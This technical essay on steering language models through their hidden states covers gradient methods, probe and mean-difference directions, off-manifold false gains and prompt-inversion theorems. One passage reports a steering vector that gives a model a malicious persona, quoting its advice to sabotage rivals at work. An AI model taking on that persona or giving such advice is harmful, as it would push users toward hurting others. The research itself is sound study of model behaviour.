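Small changes along the manifold add up in the same way, so this argument doesn't depend on there being a manifold. The manifold matters because most directions probably lead off it. If ordinary text varied in about 100 of 1,024 dimensions and the gradient were equally strong in all 1,024, 90 per cent of the gain would again come from leaving the manifold. Training should make the gradient stronger along the manifold than off it, so the real share is probably lower, but the large number of off-manifold dimensions counteracts this effect.

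Repeated steps make the drift worse. In the worked example, every step moves the vector three times as far off the plane as along it. After four steps, the attribute is 0.26 and the nearest real text is finally positive, but the vector is 3.8 from the plane, nearly twice the distance between the negative and positive texts. If decoding gets less reliable with distance, as Xu and colleagues assume, it may never produce the positive text.

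Whether a method gets that far depends on how it sets its step length. If its steps are proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, the second step would be less than a sixtieth as long as the first, so the method would almost stop there with the attribute still negative. PPLM takes full-length steps, so it would keep moving both towards the positive texts and away from the plane.

With a non-linear classifier, the gradient's direction can also get worse from one step to the next. The two classifiers in Anders and colleagues' theorem have the same gradient along the manifold only at points on the manifold. After one step the vector has left the manifold, and training no longer determines either the part of the next gradient that lies along the manifold or the part that points off it. PPLM carries its cache over from word to word, so later words start from a point already off the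 manifold.

### The score of an average

Soft tokens can produce a false gain even when no weight across the manifold is involved. Suppose that a token's embedding is a single number e and that the classifier's logit is

S(e) = 2 − 4e²

Two tokens, at e = −1 and e = +1, each have a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12. A soft token that mixes them evenly lies at e = 0, where the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The score falls back to 0.12 whichever token the method finally picks.

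The gradient is −8e, which is positive at e = −1 and negative at e = +1, so it points from either token towards the midpoint, e = 0, where it is zero. A method that can change the mixture will therefore make the two tokens equally likely and stay there. Judging by the scores alone, it would seem to have found a much better word, but it has only made the choice between two bad ones less certain.

The score can rise when the attribute does not, even if the classifier is right about every token in the vocabulary, because the score can curve between tokens. If the logit were linear, a mixture of tokens could never score higher than its highest-scoring token. In PPLM the classifier itself is linear, so any such curve comes from the layers of GPT-2.

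### Can the gradient change while the loss stays the same?

Srinivas and Fleuret's main result is that one can change a classifier's input gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss at any input. This seems to make the problem much worse, because if it applied to steering, the gradient would be arbitrary even on the manifold.

A softmax classifier computes a logit fᵢ for each class i and turns the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves them unchanged but adds ∇g to each logit's gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image network modified so that its logits depend strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer while its output probabilities stay the same.

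Most steering methods follow the gradient of a log-probability, however, and the change cancels out there:

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities pⱼ add up to one, also to the sum. The sum is subtracted, so the two additions cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradients of the loss do not change, and the loss for class i is −log pᵢ. The result therefore applies to methods that raise one of several logits, such as the image visualisations by Simonyan and colleagues, and to the images that Srinivas and Fleuret made in the comparison above. It does not apply to PPLM, which Dathathri and colleagues defined with log p(a|x). It also does not apply to a two-class classifier with a single logit, because that logit is already the difference between two softmax logits.

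At least one paper on guided generation overlooks this distinction. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites the result as a reason to distrust the classifier gradients that steer image generators, but those are gradients of log-probabilities. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that the loss is unchanged at every input, so the gradient the paper uses is unchanged too. Its practical case for classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes rests on separate experiments.

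Another argument from Srinivas and Fleuret does apply to log-probabilities. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple ε sin(mx) to the loss, where m sets how rapid it is, changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by up to mε in each coordinate. A ripple of height 0.001 with m = 10,000 can change the slope by 10. Nearly identical scores can therefore have very different gradients, but this can't explain a jump from 0.12 to 0.99, because climbing the ripple barely changes the score. In steering, the ripple would probably send steps in useless directions. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the danger is greatest where the classifier is confident, since the true gradient is then close to zero and noise can swamp it. PPLM's full-length steps would magnify that noise, unless its fluency term dominates by then.

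The argument from Anders and colleagues therefore explains large false gains. Their two classifiers have to agree only on the manifold, so their log-probabilities can differ elsewhere. In the worked example, the gradient of the log-probability is a multiple of (0, 2, 6) for one classifier and of (0, 2, 0) for the other.

### Are adversarial directions real features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the direction that fools the classifier is connected to the attribute, and is not an accident of training as described so far. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would notice it. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. On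 their account, adversarial changes work by altering non-robust features that do predict the label.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. A new classifier trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on unaltered test images, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all images from the same class were given the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

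Leftover weights can't explain this. If the changes in the worked example were entirely in the third coordinate, a new classifier trained on the altered points would learn to rely on that coordinate. It would then do no better than chance on real texts, because the third coordinate is zero for all of them. The changes to the photographs must therefore have carried information about real images.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and later work supports a mixture of causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separated two kinds of adversarial example by training four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. If an adversarial change also shifts the copies' predictions, it probably alters a feature that all the networks learned from the data. If only the attacked network's prediction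 shifts, the paper calls the change a bug. Leftover random weights should produce bugs, since they differ from copy to copy.

Both kinds were common on CIFAR-10 when the changes were small. When each pixel could change by at most 3/255 of the brightness range, about 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment with changes chosen to fool only the attacked network. The new classifiers scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed wrong ones, about what guessing would give.

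The two kinds are not sharply distinct. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to meaningful ones. An altered input can also contain a real feature and still be off the manifold. For example, faint traces of a frog added to a photograph of a dog may be typical of frogs, but the combination does not occur in unaltered photographs.

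The two accounts predict different false gains in steered text. A gain that comes from leftover weights should mostly vanish when the method turns the vector into words, and it shouldn't appear in a classifier trained from a different random start. A gain from a real feature can persist in the words and appear in the second classifier too. Suppose positive reviews in the training set contain more exclamation marks. Following the gradient might then add exclamation marks to a complaint, and a second classifier trained on the same reviews would also score the result as positive. Keeping the vectors on the manifold would not prevent this, because angry reviews with exclamation marks are natural text. Separately, a feature that predicts an attribute may not make the language model write text with that attribute.

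The relabelling experiments used images, but there is some evidence that leaving the manifold matters for text classifiers too. Nguyen and Luu found that when an attacker swaps words to fool a classifier, the text's embedding tends to move away from those of natural texts. Before classifying each text, they replaced its embedding with a close match from a generative model of natural-text embeddings. Under one synonym-swapping attack on news articles, this raised the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 39.2% to 70.0%, while accuracy on unaltered articles stayed at about 94%. Some of the improvement may come from randomness in how they chose the replacement, which makes the classifier harder to attack. The remaining 24-point gap from accuracy on unaltered articles could be due to real features or to the generative model capturing the manifold imperfectly.

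## Does the direction that detects an attribute also produce it?

A linear classifier's weight vector is the direction in which its score rises fastest. Training chooses that direction to separate texts with the attribute from texts without it, whereas steering needs a direction that makes a language model write texts with the attribute. The simplest alternative is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of texts with the attribute minus that of texts without it. The two directions can differ greatly even if the classifier makes as few errors as possible and unlimited data determine every weight. In that case, the difference does not come from gradient components that the data leave undetermined.

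### Why the weights differ from the mean difference

Suppose the hidden states of texts without the attribute follow a normal distribution around μ₀, and those of texts with it follow one around μ₁. Both distributions have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. By Bayes' rule, the logit of the best possible classifier is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, plus a constant:

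S(h) = −½ (h − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₁) + ½ (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₀) + constant

The terms that are quadratic in h cancel. What remains is linear, S(h) = w · h + b, with

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

If Σ is the identity matrix, the weights equal the mean difference. *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that adding a mean difference to a hidden state is also a gradient step. In general, the weights and the mean difference point in the same direction only if the mean difference lies along a principal axis of Σ, one of the uncorrelated directions into which the variation can be split.

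Along each principal axis, the formula divides the mean difference by the variance, so an axis where both are 0.01 gets the same weight as an axis where both are 1. This does no harm in detection, because real hidden states hardly vary along the first axis and it contributes little to their scores. But a gradient step moves the hidden state equally far along both axes, and a movement of 1 is one standard deviation on the second axis and ten on the first.

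### A classifier that subtracts noise

Take two features that each have a standard deviation of 1 within a class and a correlation of 0.9. The mean difference is (1, 0), so the second feature is the same on average in both classes. To make this concrete, suppose the first feature rises with praise but also with formal wording, while the second rises only with formal wording. The formula gives

w = (1 / 0.19) · (1, −0.9) ≈ (5.3, −4.7)

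The large negative weight helps detection because a high value of the first feature could come from praise or from formality, and subtracting the second feature removes most of that ambiguity. In steering, the same weight makes the method lower formality. Lowering the second feature by 1 raises the logit by 4.7, almost as much as raising the first feature by 1, but adds no praise.

In *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, Haufe and colleagues (2014) describe the same effect in brain recordings. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. A filter can give a large weight to a sensor that picks up only noise, because that noise has to be subtracted from the other sensors. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it into a pattern,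 which here is the mean difference, Σw.

We compare steps in the two directions by their Mahalanobis length, which takes the correlation into account. For a step x, this length is √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x). It measures the step in standard deviations, so a step against the correlation counts as longer than a step of the same Euclidean length along it. The steps below start at the centre of the texts without the attribute.

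| Step | Change in the two features | Rise in the logit | Mahalanobis distance from the start | Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the texts with the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 along the mean difference | (1, 0) | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Length 1 along the weights | (0.74, −0.67) | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Length 3 along the mean difference | (3, 0) | 15.8 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Length 3 along the weights | (2.23, −2.01) | 21.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

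The step of length 1 along the weights covers almost the largest Mahalanobis distance possible for a step of that length. It still ends among the texts with the attribute, only 1.0 from their centre, so a short step does not take the vector off the manifold in this example. A step of length 3 along either direction leaves the dense region, and the step along the weights ends further out and gives the higher logit. The logit depends on the ratio of two densities, so it can keep rising where both are close to zero.

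The gradient is the steepest direction only if we measure steps by their Euclidean length. Among steps with the same Mahalanobis length, the one along the mean difference raises the logit most. In this example it does only slightly better than the gradient, raising the logit by 2.29 per unit of Mahalanobis length against 2.24, but the two steps change the features differently. To raise the logit by 5.3, a step along the mean difference moves the first feature by 1, while a step along the gradient moves it by 0.55 and produces the rest of the rise by lowering formality.

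Choosing real words doesn't remove this problem. With these weights, PPLM would favour informal words, and the finished text would score higher without containing more praise.

Classifiers trained on the same texts can steer differently, because how far the weights turn away from the mean difference also depends on training. If a logistic classifier starts with all weights at zero and the classes are equally large, its first gradient step is exactly along the mean difference, and the weights turn towards Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) only as training continues. A strong penalty on large weights also keeps their direction close to that of the mean difference.

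The mean difference also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the texts with praise are also longer, adding the mean difference may lengthen the output too. The mean difference describes how the model represents texts with the attribute, but the model may not use all of those features to write them.

### Comparisons in language models

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues steered a LLaMA model towards truthful answers using either probe weights or mean differences, and mean differences worked better. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that mean differences recognised true statements about as well as other probes did, but had more influence on the model's output.

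Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested the two directions on a much larger scale, using 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts. In half, GPT-4o-mini answered an instruction and worked the concept into its answer. The other half were ordinary answers by the Gemma model.

The two directions detected concepts about equally well. Wu and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. The probe direction averaged 0.940 and the mean-difference direction averaged 0.942, a gap that was not statistically significant. The test texts included hard cases that used a related word in another sense.

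For steering, they added each direction to the hidden states while the model answered ten instructions per concept. They tried 14 strengths, using half of the instructions to choose the best one and the other half to score it. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The mean difference averaged 0.239 and the probe 0.098, and the mean difference scored higher at all four layers. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

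Other results in *AxBench* also suggest that a direction that detects a concept better may not produce it better. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits hidden states into many features, each of which may stand for a concept. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best detected a concept, instead of the one with a matching description, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. They also trained a single direction, called ReFT-r1, to do both, and it scored 0.938 in detection and 0.543 in steering. So one direction can do both reasonably well if training rewards both. Training for production alone did not guarantee good steering, and a vector trained only to make texts with the concept more likely scored 0.026.

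Direction alone may not explain the gap between the probe and the mean difference. Wu and colleagues multiplied each strength by the largest value the direction gave any test text. A probe's weights tend to point along directions in which hidden states vary little, so its largest values were probably smaller and its steps shorter. In the example with two features, the standard deviation along the weights is about a third of that along the mean difference. The combined rating also doesn't separate a missing concept from garbled text, and neither *AxBench* score shows how far the probe's own score rose during steering. The probe's failure is therefore consistent with false gains but doesn't demonstrate them.

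Zhao and colleagues got more mixed results with four models and three attributes. They used probe weights, as in *Inference-Time Intervention*, and mean differences, as in Contrastive Activation Addition. Separate models judged the finished answers. Each pair in the table lists the probe result first and the mean-difference result second.

| Model | Helpfulness: wins against unsteered answers (%) | Truthfulness × informativeness (%) | Toxicity (lower is better) |
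|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 50.5 / 52.8 | 34.7 / 35.0 | 0.243 / 0.244 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.8 / 53.4 | 46.4 / 45.9 | 0.165 / 0.190 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 / 53.8 | 54.4 / 51.7 | 0.185 / 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 / 50.4 | 65.8 / 67.9 | 0.168 / 0.185 |

On every model, the mean difference was better for helpfulness and the probe was at least as good for toxicity. For truthfulness, the better direction depended on the model. Zhao and colleagues gave the probe an advantage by tuning the strength for it, and gave the mean difference one by choosing the layers where it worked best in tests. They also had far more data per concept than Wu and colleagues, with 10,000 sentences for toxicity. Chance may have more effect on the weights of a probe trained on 144 texts.

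A newer comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agrees with *AxBench*. It trained 23 methods on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. On Gemma-2-2B, the mean difference raised the combined rating by at least 0.1, the cutoff for inclusion in one of the paper's comparisons, and the probe did not. The mean difference raised the concept rating by 0.31 points out of 2, but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the concept rating rose by the same amount, but fluency fell by 0.58.

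These ratings come from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and are only moderately reliable. In a check for *AxBench* that Yang and colleagues cite, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as two people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

### Following the gradient of a curved score

A non-linear classifier's gradient depends on the hidden state, so a method can take several steps and recompute the direction after each one. Work on recent models has revived this approach, which resembles PPLM more than adding a fixed vector does.

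In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with two hidden layers to recognise six conversational tones or ten debating styles. Their method, K-Steering, changes the hidden states of Llama, Mistral and OLMo models with 3 to 7 billion parameters in steps that raise the classifier's average logit for the wanted classes and lower it for the unwanted ones. The classifier was trained only on hidden states from the last position of a text, but K-Steering applies it at every position, so some of its inputs may be unfamiliar even before the first step.

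K-Steering follows the gradient of raw softmax logits, so Srinivas and Fleuret's warning about adding the same function to every logit partly applies. The added function stays in the gradient if the user names only wanted classes, but cancels out if the user also names unwanted ones, because K-Steering then uses the difference between the average logits of the two groups.

Oozeer and colleagues compared one-step K-Steering with the mean difference. For each method, they searched for the greatest strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the output coherent. A separate classifier on the steered model's final layer then measured the effect. When the target was a single tone, K-Steering raised the probability of that tone by 0.37 on OLMo, compared with 0.11 for the mean difference. For debating styles on Llama, the increases were 0.56 and 0.02, respectively.

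Those numbers are again scores on hidden states, so Oozeer and colleagues also had a language model judge the text. For each of the 15 settings, they picked the case with the widest gap between the methods' classifier scores. K-Steering had the higher classifier score in all 15 cases, and the judge agreed in 10. Random guessing would agree in at least 10 about 15% of the time. In one disagreement, for single debating styles on Llama, the gap in classifier scores must have been at least 0.54, the average over all styles, yet the judge rated K-Steering at 0.37 and the mean difference at 0.38. The gain measured by the classifier there looks false, or at least greatly exaggerated.

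Large steps damaged the text. In one test on Llama, Oozeer and colleagues steered towards arguments from evidence and away from straw-man arguments, and gave the text a combined rating for strength of effect and coherence. With step sizes up to 1, the rating kept improving over as many as ten steps. With sizes between 1 and 3, it peaked within a few steps, and with larger sizes the text soon lost coherence and the rating fell to zero. The best size also varied by layer, from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27. When they applied each method at every layer, neither K-Steering nor the mean difference was clearly better by this rating.

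RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows the gradient of a value function, a three-layer network trained on a reward model's ratings of answers to score hidden states. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, RE-Control reduced toxicity more than either linear direction on all four models, but did worse than both on truthfulness. On Llama, it scored 47.0% on truthfulness, slightly above the unsteered model's 45.0%. Zhao and colleagues warn that such methods depend on an accurate scorer and that an inaccurate one can make steering useless or harmful. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which trains the value function on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, improves on RE-Control's results but still needs careful tuning of the step size and number of steps, and the best settings may differ between subject areas.

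Zhao and colleagues' own method, ODESteer, fits a logistic regression to 8,000 random combinations of products of the hidden state's coordinates, which makes the classifier non-linear. ODESteer then takes ten steps along the gradient, dividing the gradient by its length each time, as PPLM does for sentiment. The path's total length was 4 to 6 for Llama and 20 to 23 for Falcon, so a length that suits one model can be far too long or too short for another.

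They prove that the score rises almost everywhere along the ideal path, which they approximate with ten small steps, and describe this as a guarantee that the hidden state will enter the desirable region and stay there. But they define the desirable region as the set of vectors with a score above zero, so the guarantee concerns only the score. It would also hold for a path that led off the manifold.

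In experiments on Llama, ODESteer raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness to 63.2%, compared with 54.4% for the linear probe, and lowered toxicity to 0.116, compared with 0.185. Most of the improvement came from the non-linear score, since a single step already reached 62.1%. The side effects were small at these path lengths, with perplexity rising from 19.1 to 21.0 and the share of informative answers falling from 97.4% to 94.4%.

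ODESteer did less well on Yang and colleagues' concepts. Neither it nor the linear probe appears in their comparison of methods that raised the combined rating by at least 0.1 on Gemma-2-2B, although they tried 14 steering strengths. Their task was different because the model had to bring a given concept into answers on any subject, and they had only 144 training texts per concept.

Methods that learn from the text they produce have done better on such concepts. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move hidden states in three steps so that the language model would assign a high probability to answers containing the concept. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.113 on the *AxBench* scale for concepts absent from its training data, slightly above prompting's 1.091. In their tests, steering with the mean difference collapsed at high strengths, while their method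 kept relevance and fluency high. Yang and colleagues got less favourable results on the smaller Gemma model, where the method raised the concept rating by 1.06 points but lowered relevance by 0.67. None of the steering methods they tested expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere.

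## Can any real text produce a steered hidden state?

A prompt produces a language model's hidden states through the model's ordinary computation, while steering changes them directly. Mishra and colleagues proved that, for the usual ways of building a steering vector, almost surely no prompt produces the steered states by itself. If one did, steering would only be an indirect way of prompting, and a classifier would still be scoring vectors that belong to real text.

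The map from prompts to hidden states can't be surjective, meaning it can't reach every vector in the space, because there are finitely many prompts and infinitely many vectors. But this doesn't show that a steered state is one that no prompt can produce. A mean-difference steering vector is computed from the hidden states of real prompts, so adding it to one real hidden state might conceivably produce another.

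### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

The proof extends Nikolaou and colleagues' result that the map is injective, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states. They treat a hidden state as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic because it combines additions, multiplications, exponentials and similar smooth operations. Real-analytic means that near any setting of the weights, a Taylor series (an infinite polynomial) gives the function's exact value. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere. The sine function, for example, is zero at separate points but never along a whole interval. With more variables, the zeros can form curves or surfaces, but these have no volume.

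Let r(s; θ) be the hidden state at the last token of prompt s when the weights are θ. For two different prompts,

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is real-analytic, and it is zero exactly when the prompts collide. A single setting of the weights without a collision therefore proves that the colliding settings have no volume. Such a setting is easy to build. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can switch off the layers, so that the hidden state is just the last token's embedding plus its position, and give the two tokens different embeddings.

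Random initial weights have zero probability of causing a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that gradient descent preserves this property, because a training step can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into one with no volume. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights, so exceptions can exist. For example, a model in which two tokens have identical embeddings produces the same hidden states for either one, but someone would have to build it that way deliberately.

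### Three kinds of steering vector

Mishra and colleagues consider steering that adds a vector λv to the hidden states of one layer at every position. Let r̃ᵢ be the steered hidden state at position i of the original prompt, and r′ₖ the natural one at position k of some other prompt. The two collide when

g = ‖r′ₖ − r̃ᵢ‖² = 0

Each of their three theorems follows the same route as the injectivity proof: g is real-analytic, and it isn't zero everywhere.

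The simplest theorem concerns a vector v drawn at random, independently of the weights. Intuitively, a random shift has zero probability of landing exactly on one of finitely many points. When v is zero, g is the function h from the injectivity proof, and h isn't zero everywhere, so g isn't either.

Mean differences need a separate theorem because they depend on the weights. An average of real-analytic functions is also real-analytic, so g becomes a real-analytic function of the weights alone, and Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g isn't zero. They require at least two prompts in each of the two sets being compared. If each set had only one prompt, and the one without the attribute were the original prompt, adding the difference at the last token would give exactly the other prompt's hidden state.

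The proof also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token throughout a set. The second assumption fails as written for chat models, whose input format puts the same marker tokens around every message. The proof probably still holds, because it mainly has to rule out the case where every prompt with the attribute ends in one token and every prompt without it ends in another. A shared format makes both sets end in the same token.

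A real text can still match a steered hidden state at one position if someone chooses v as the difference between another prompt's natural hidden state and the unsteered one. The third theorem shows that the next hidden states then differ almost surely, so matching a whole sequence would require another coincidence of probability zero at each later position.

### Searching for the prompt behind a steered state

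Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from its hidden states. A hidden state depends only on the current token and those before it, so SipIt can work from left to right. At each position it tries tokens until one reproduces the given hidden state, then keeps that token and moves on. It uses a gradient to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states in 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order.

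Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. One of their steering vectors gave the model a malicious persona, and they tested it on ten questions. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural hidden states on all three models. When given steered hidden states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced a hidden state close to the steered one.

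They then took the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually gave back the original prompt exactly, and otherwise gave a prompt that differed from it at only a few positions. One prompt was a question about how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. Without steering, Llama's answer was to set clear goals, learn new skills and build a strong network. With steering, its answer was to waste no time on mediocre people and not hesitate to sabotage those in the way. The prompt nearest to the steered hidden states was the original question, word for word, so it produced the harmless answer again.

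This search covers only prompts of the same length, position by position, and no experiment could try all longer ones. The failure at the first token was also predictable, since another token would have to differ from the original by exactly λv. The original prompt stayed nearest even when Mishra and colleagues increased λ, which is more informative than the first-token failure.

Part of the explanation is another theorem from Nikolaou and colleagues. If a shift is shorter than half the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two candidate tokens, SipIt still returns the original text. Longer shifts can leave the nearest token unchanged too, because direction matters as well as length. Let u be the shift and D the difference between another token's hidden state and the original's. The other token becomes the nearer one only if

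u · D > ½‖D‖²

In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and D is typically about 0.03, so u would have to be about 16 times as long as D. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens will contain some that happen to align better, which lowers the factor to roughly three. Steering vectors are not random directions, but there is little reason to expect a vector for a character trait to point from one token's hidden state towards another's.

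### What the proof leaves open

The theorems cover vectors that are computed once and then added. They don't cover PPLM, which recomputes a gradient at each step and changes cached keys and values, or K-Steering, which also recomputes its gradient. A similar proof may be possible for these methods, since the gradient of a real-analytic function is also real-analytic, but it would require constructing suitable weights for each one. The result can't hold for every method that uses gradients, because MuCoLa replaces its vectors with embeddings of real tokens at each step, so a prompt made of those tokens produces exactly the same hidden states.

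Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which the proof doesn't account for. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values per coordinate. In a sample drawn from 100,000 texts, 1,713 pairs of prompts then had identical hidden states. Rounding to 8 bits produced no such collisions. He used one scale for a whole layer, so a few extreme coordinates could make the rounding steps large for all the others. Rounding the weights seems to matter less. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and Mishra and colleagues got similar inversion results from a 4-bit version of Llama.

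At ordinary 16-bit precision, the map from long prompts to last-token hidden states cannot be exactly injective. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits each there are at most 2^65,536 different hidden states. With about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than hidden states, so some prompts must share a hidden state at the last token. The "probability zero" of a collision is therefore an idealisation on a real computer, although nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish and there is no practical way to find a colliding pair.

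The most important open question is whether a steered hidden state that no prompt produces exactly might still lie very near one that a prompt does produce. Mishra and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Why unreachability can't identify a false gain

Steering toward the malicious persona succeeded, since the attribute appeared in the finished text. Yet no real text can produce the resulting hidden states, and the same is true of failed attempts. If the manifold is strictly the set of hidden states that real text can produce, both successful and failed steering leave it, so being off the manifold doesn't distinguish true gains from false ones.

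*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives evidence that steering outcomes vary among unreachable states. The same intervention can work for one prompt or concept and fail for another, and the strength needed also varies. The dataset covers 150 concepts and 1.4 million steered texts, each labelled for whether steering worked. The paper proposes predicting the outcome from the hidden states at the first few generated tokens, which requires unreachable states to differ from one another.

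The theorems about unreachable hidden states also don't show that steering produces behaviour that prompts cannot, because different hidden states can lead to similar text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) found text inputs that reproduced the effect of an "answer in German" steering vector almost perfectly. In the *AxBench* tests, asking for a concept worked much better than adding a mean difference.

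Distance from the region where natural hidden states lie is a more promising guide. Xu and colleagues assumed that decoding gets less reliable with distance, and from this they derived curves for the model's ability to give a coherent answer. The curves fit the measured results well, but this supports the role of distance only indirectly, because the researchers plotted them against steering strength and assumed that stronger steering moves hidden states further from the region.

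In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's later layers change vectors near a natural hidden state. They took points on circles through the hidden state, keeping the vector's length constant, and passed each point through one or more layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The layers drew neighbouring points together more around natural hidden states than elsewhere, and the researchers call these areas attracting basins. If steering moves a vector a short way, the later layers can therefore bring it closer to natural ones before the model outputs a word, even though no prompt produced the steered vector.

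Mahalanobis distance is likely to miss some unnatural hidden states because it uses only the mean and covariance. Finlayson and colleagues also generated artificial hidden states that matched natural ones on both. The model's layers treated them differently, often shortening them where they would have lengthened natural ones. At the best layer, this change in length distinguished natural from artificial states with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997, depending on the model. After more layers, the artificial states behaved increasingly like natural ones, which the paper interprets as error correction. Some of these experiments removed almost all of the preceding text, so the effect may differ in ordinary use.

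On this account, successful steering moves a hidden state from one basin into another. To test this, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama from English to Chinese, adjusting the strength for each hidden state so that the state landed in the Chinese basin. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also supports staying near natural hidden states. On simple tasks, such as finding the day four days after Monday, steering along a curved surface fitted to natural hidden states gave outputs closer to unsteered ones than steering in a straight line did.

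Neither distance nor the response of later layers shows whether the text has the attribute, so one also has to examine the text the model then generates. For example, a hidden state in the middle of the English basin is natural, but steering towards Chinese has failed if it ends there.

### Soft tokens whose nearest words mean something else

The theorems don't cover soft tokens, which replace the prompt's own embeddings, but an earlier experiment found a similar gap between vectors and text. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used prompt tuning, which keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a short sequence of soft tokens placed before the input. They asked whether the words nearest to these tokens reveal what the tokens make the model do.

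They trained soft tokens for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, adding a penalty for distance from the embeddings of an unrelated text:

loss = task error + γ · (squared distance from the text's embeddings, per token)

With γ = 0.01, they repeated this for 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For comparison, they trained soft tokens of the same length without the penalty. The last column of the table gives the word overlap (F1) between the unrelated text and the words nearest to the trained soft tokens.

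| Task | Accuracy without the penalty (%) | Accuracy with the penalty (%) | Overlap with the unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| Topic of a news article | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

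In one case, soft tokens classified news articles with 89.2% accuracy, even though their nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. The nearest words did not always match the intended text exactly, and sometimes the word that differed was related to the task. For example, training on film reviews changed "passive" to "terrible" in a sentence about "passive sheep".

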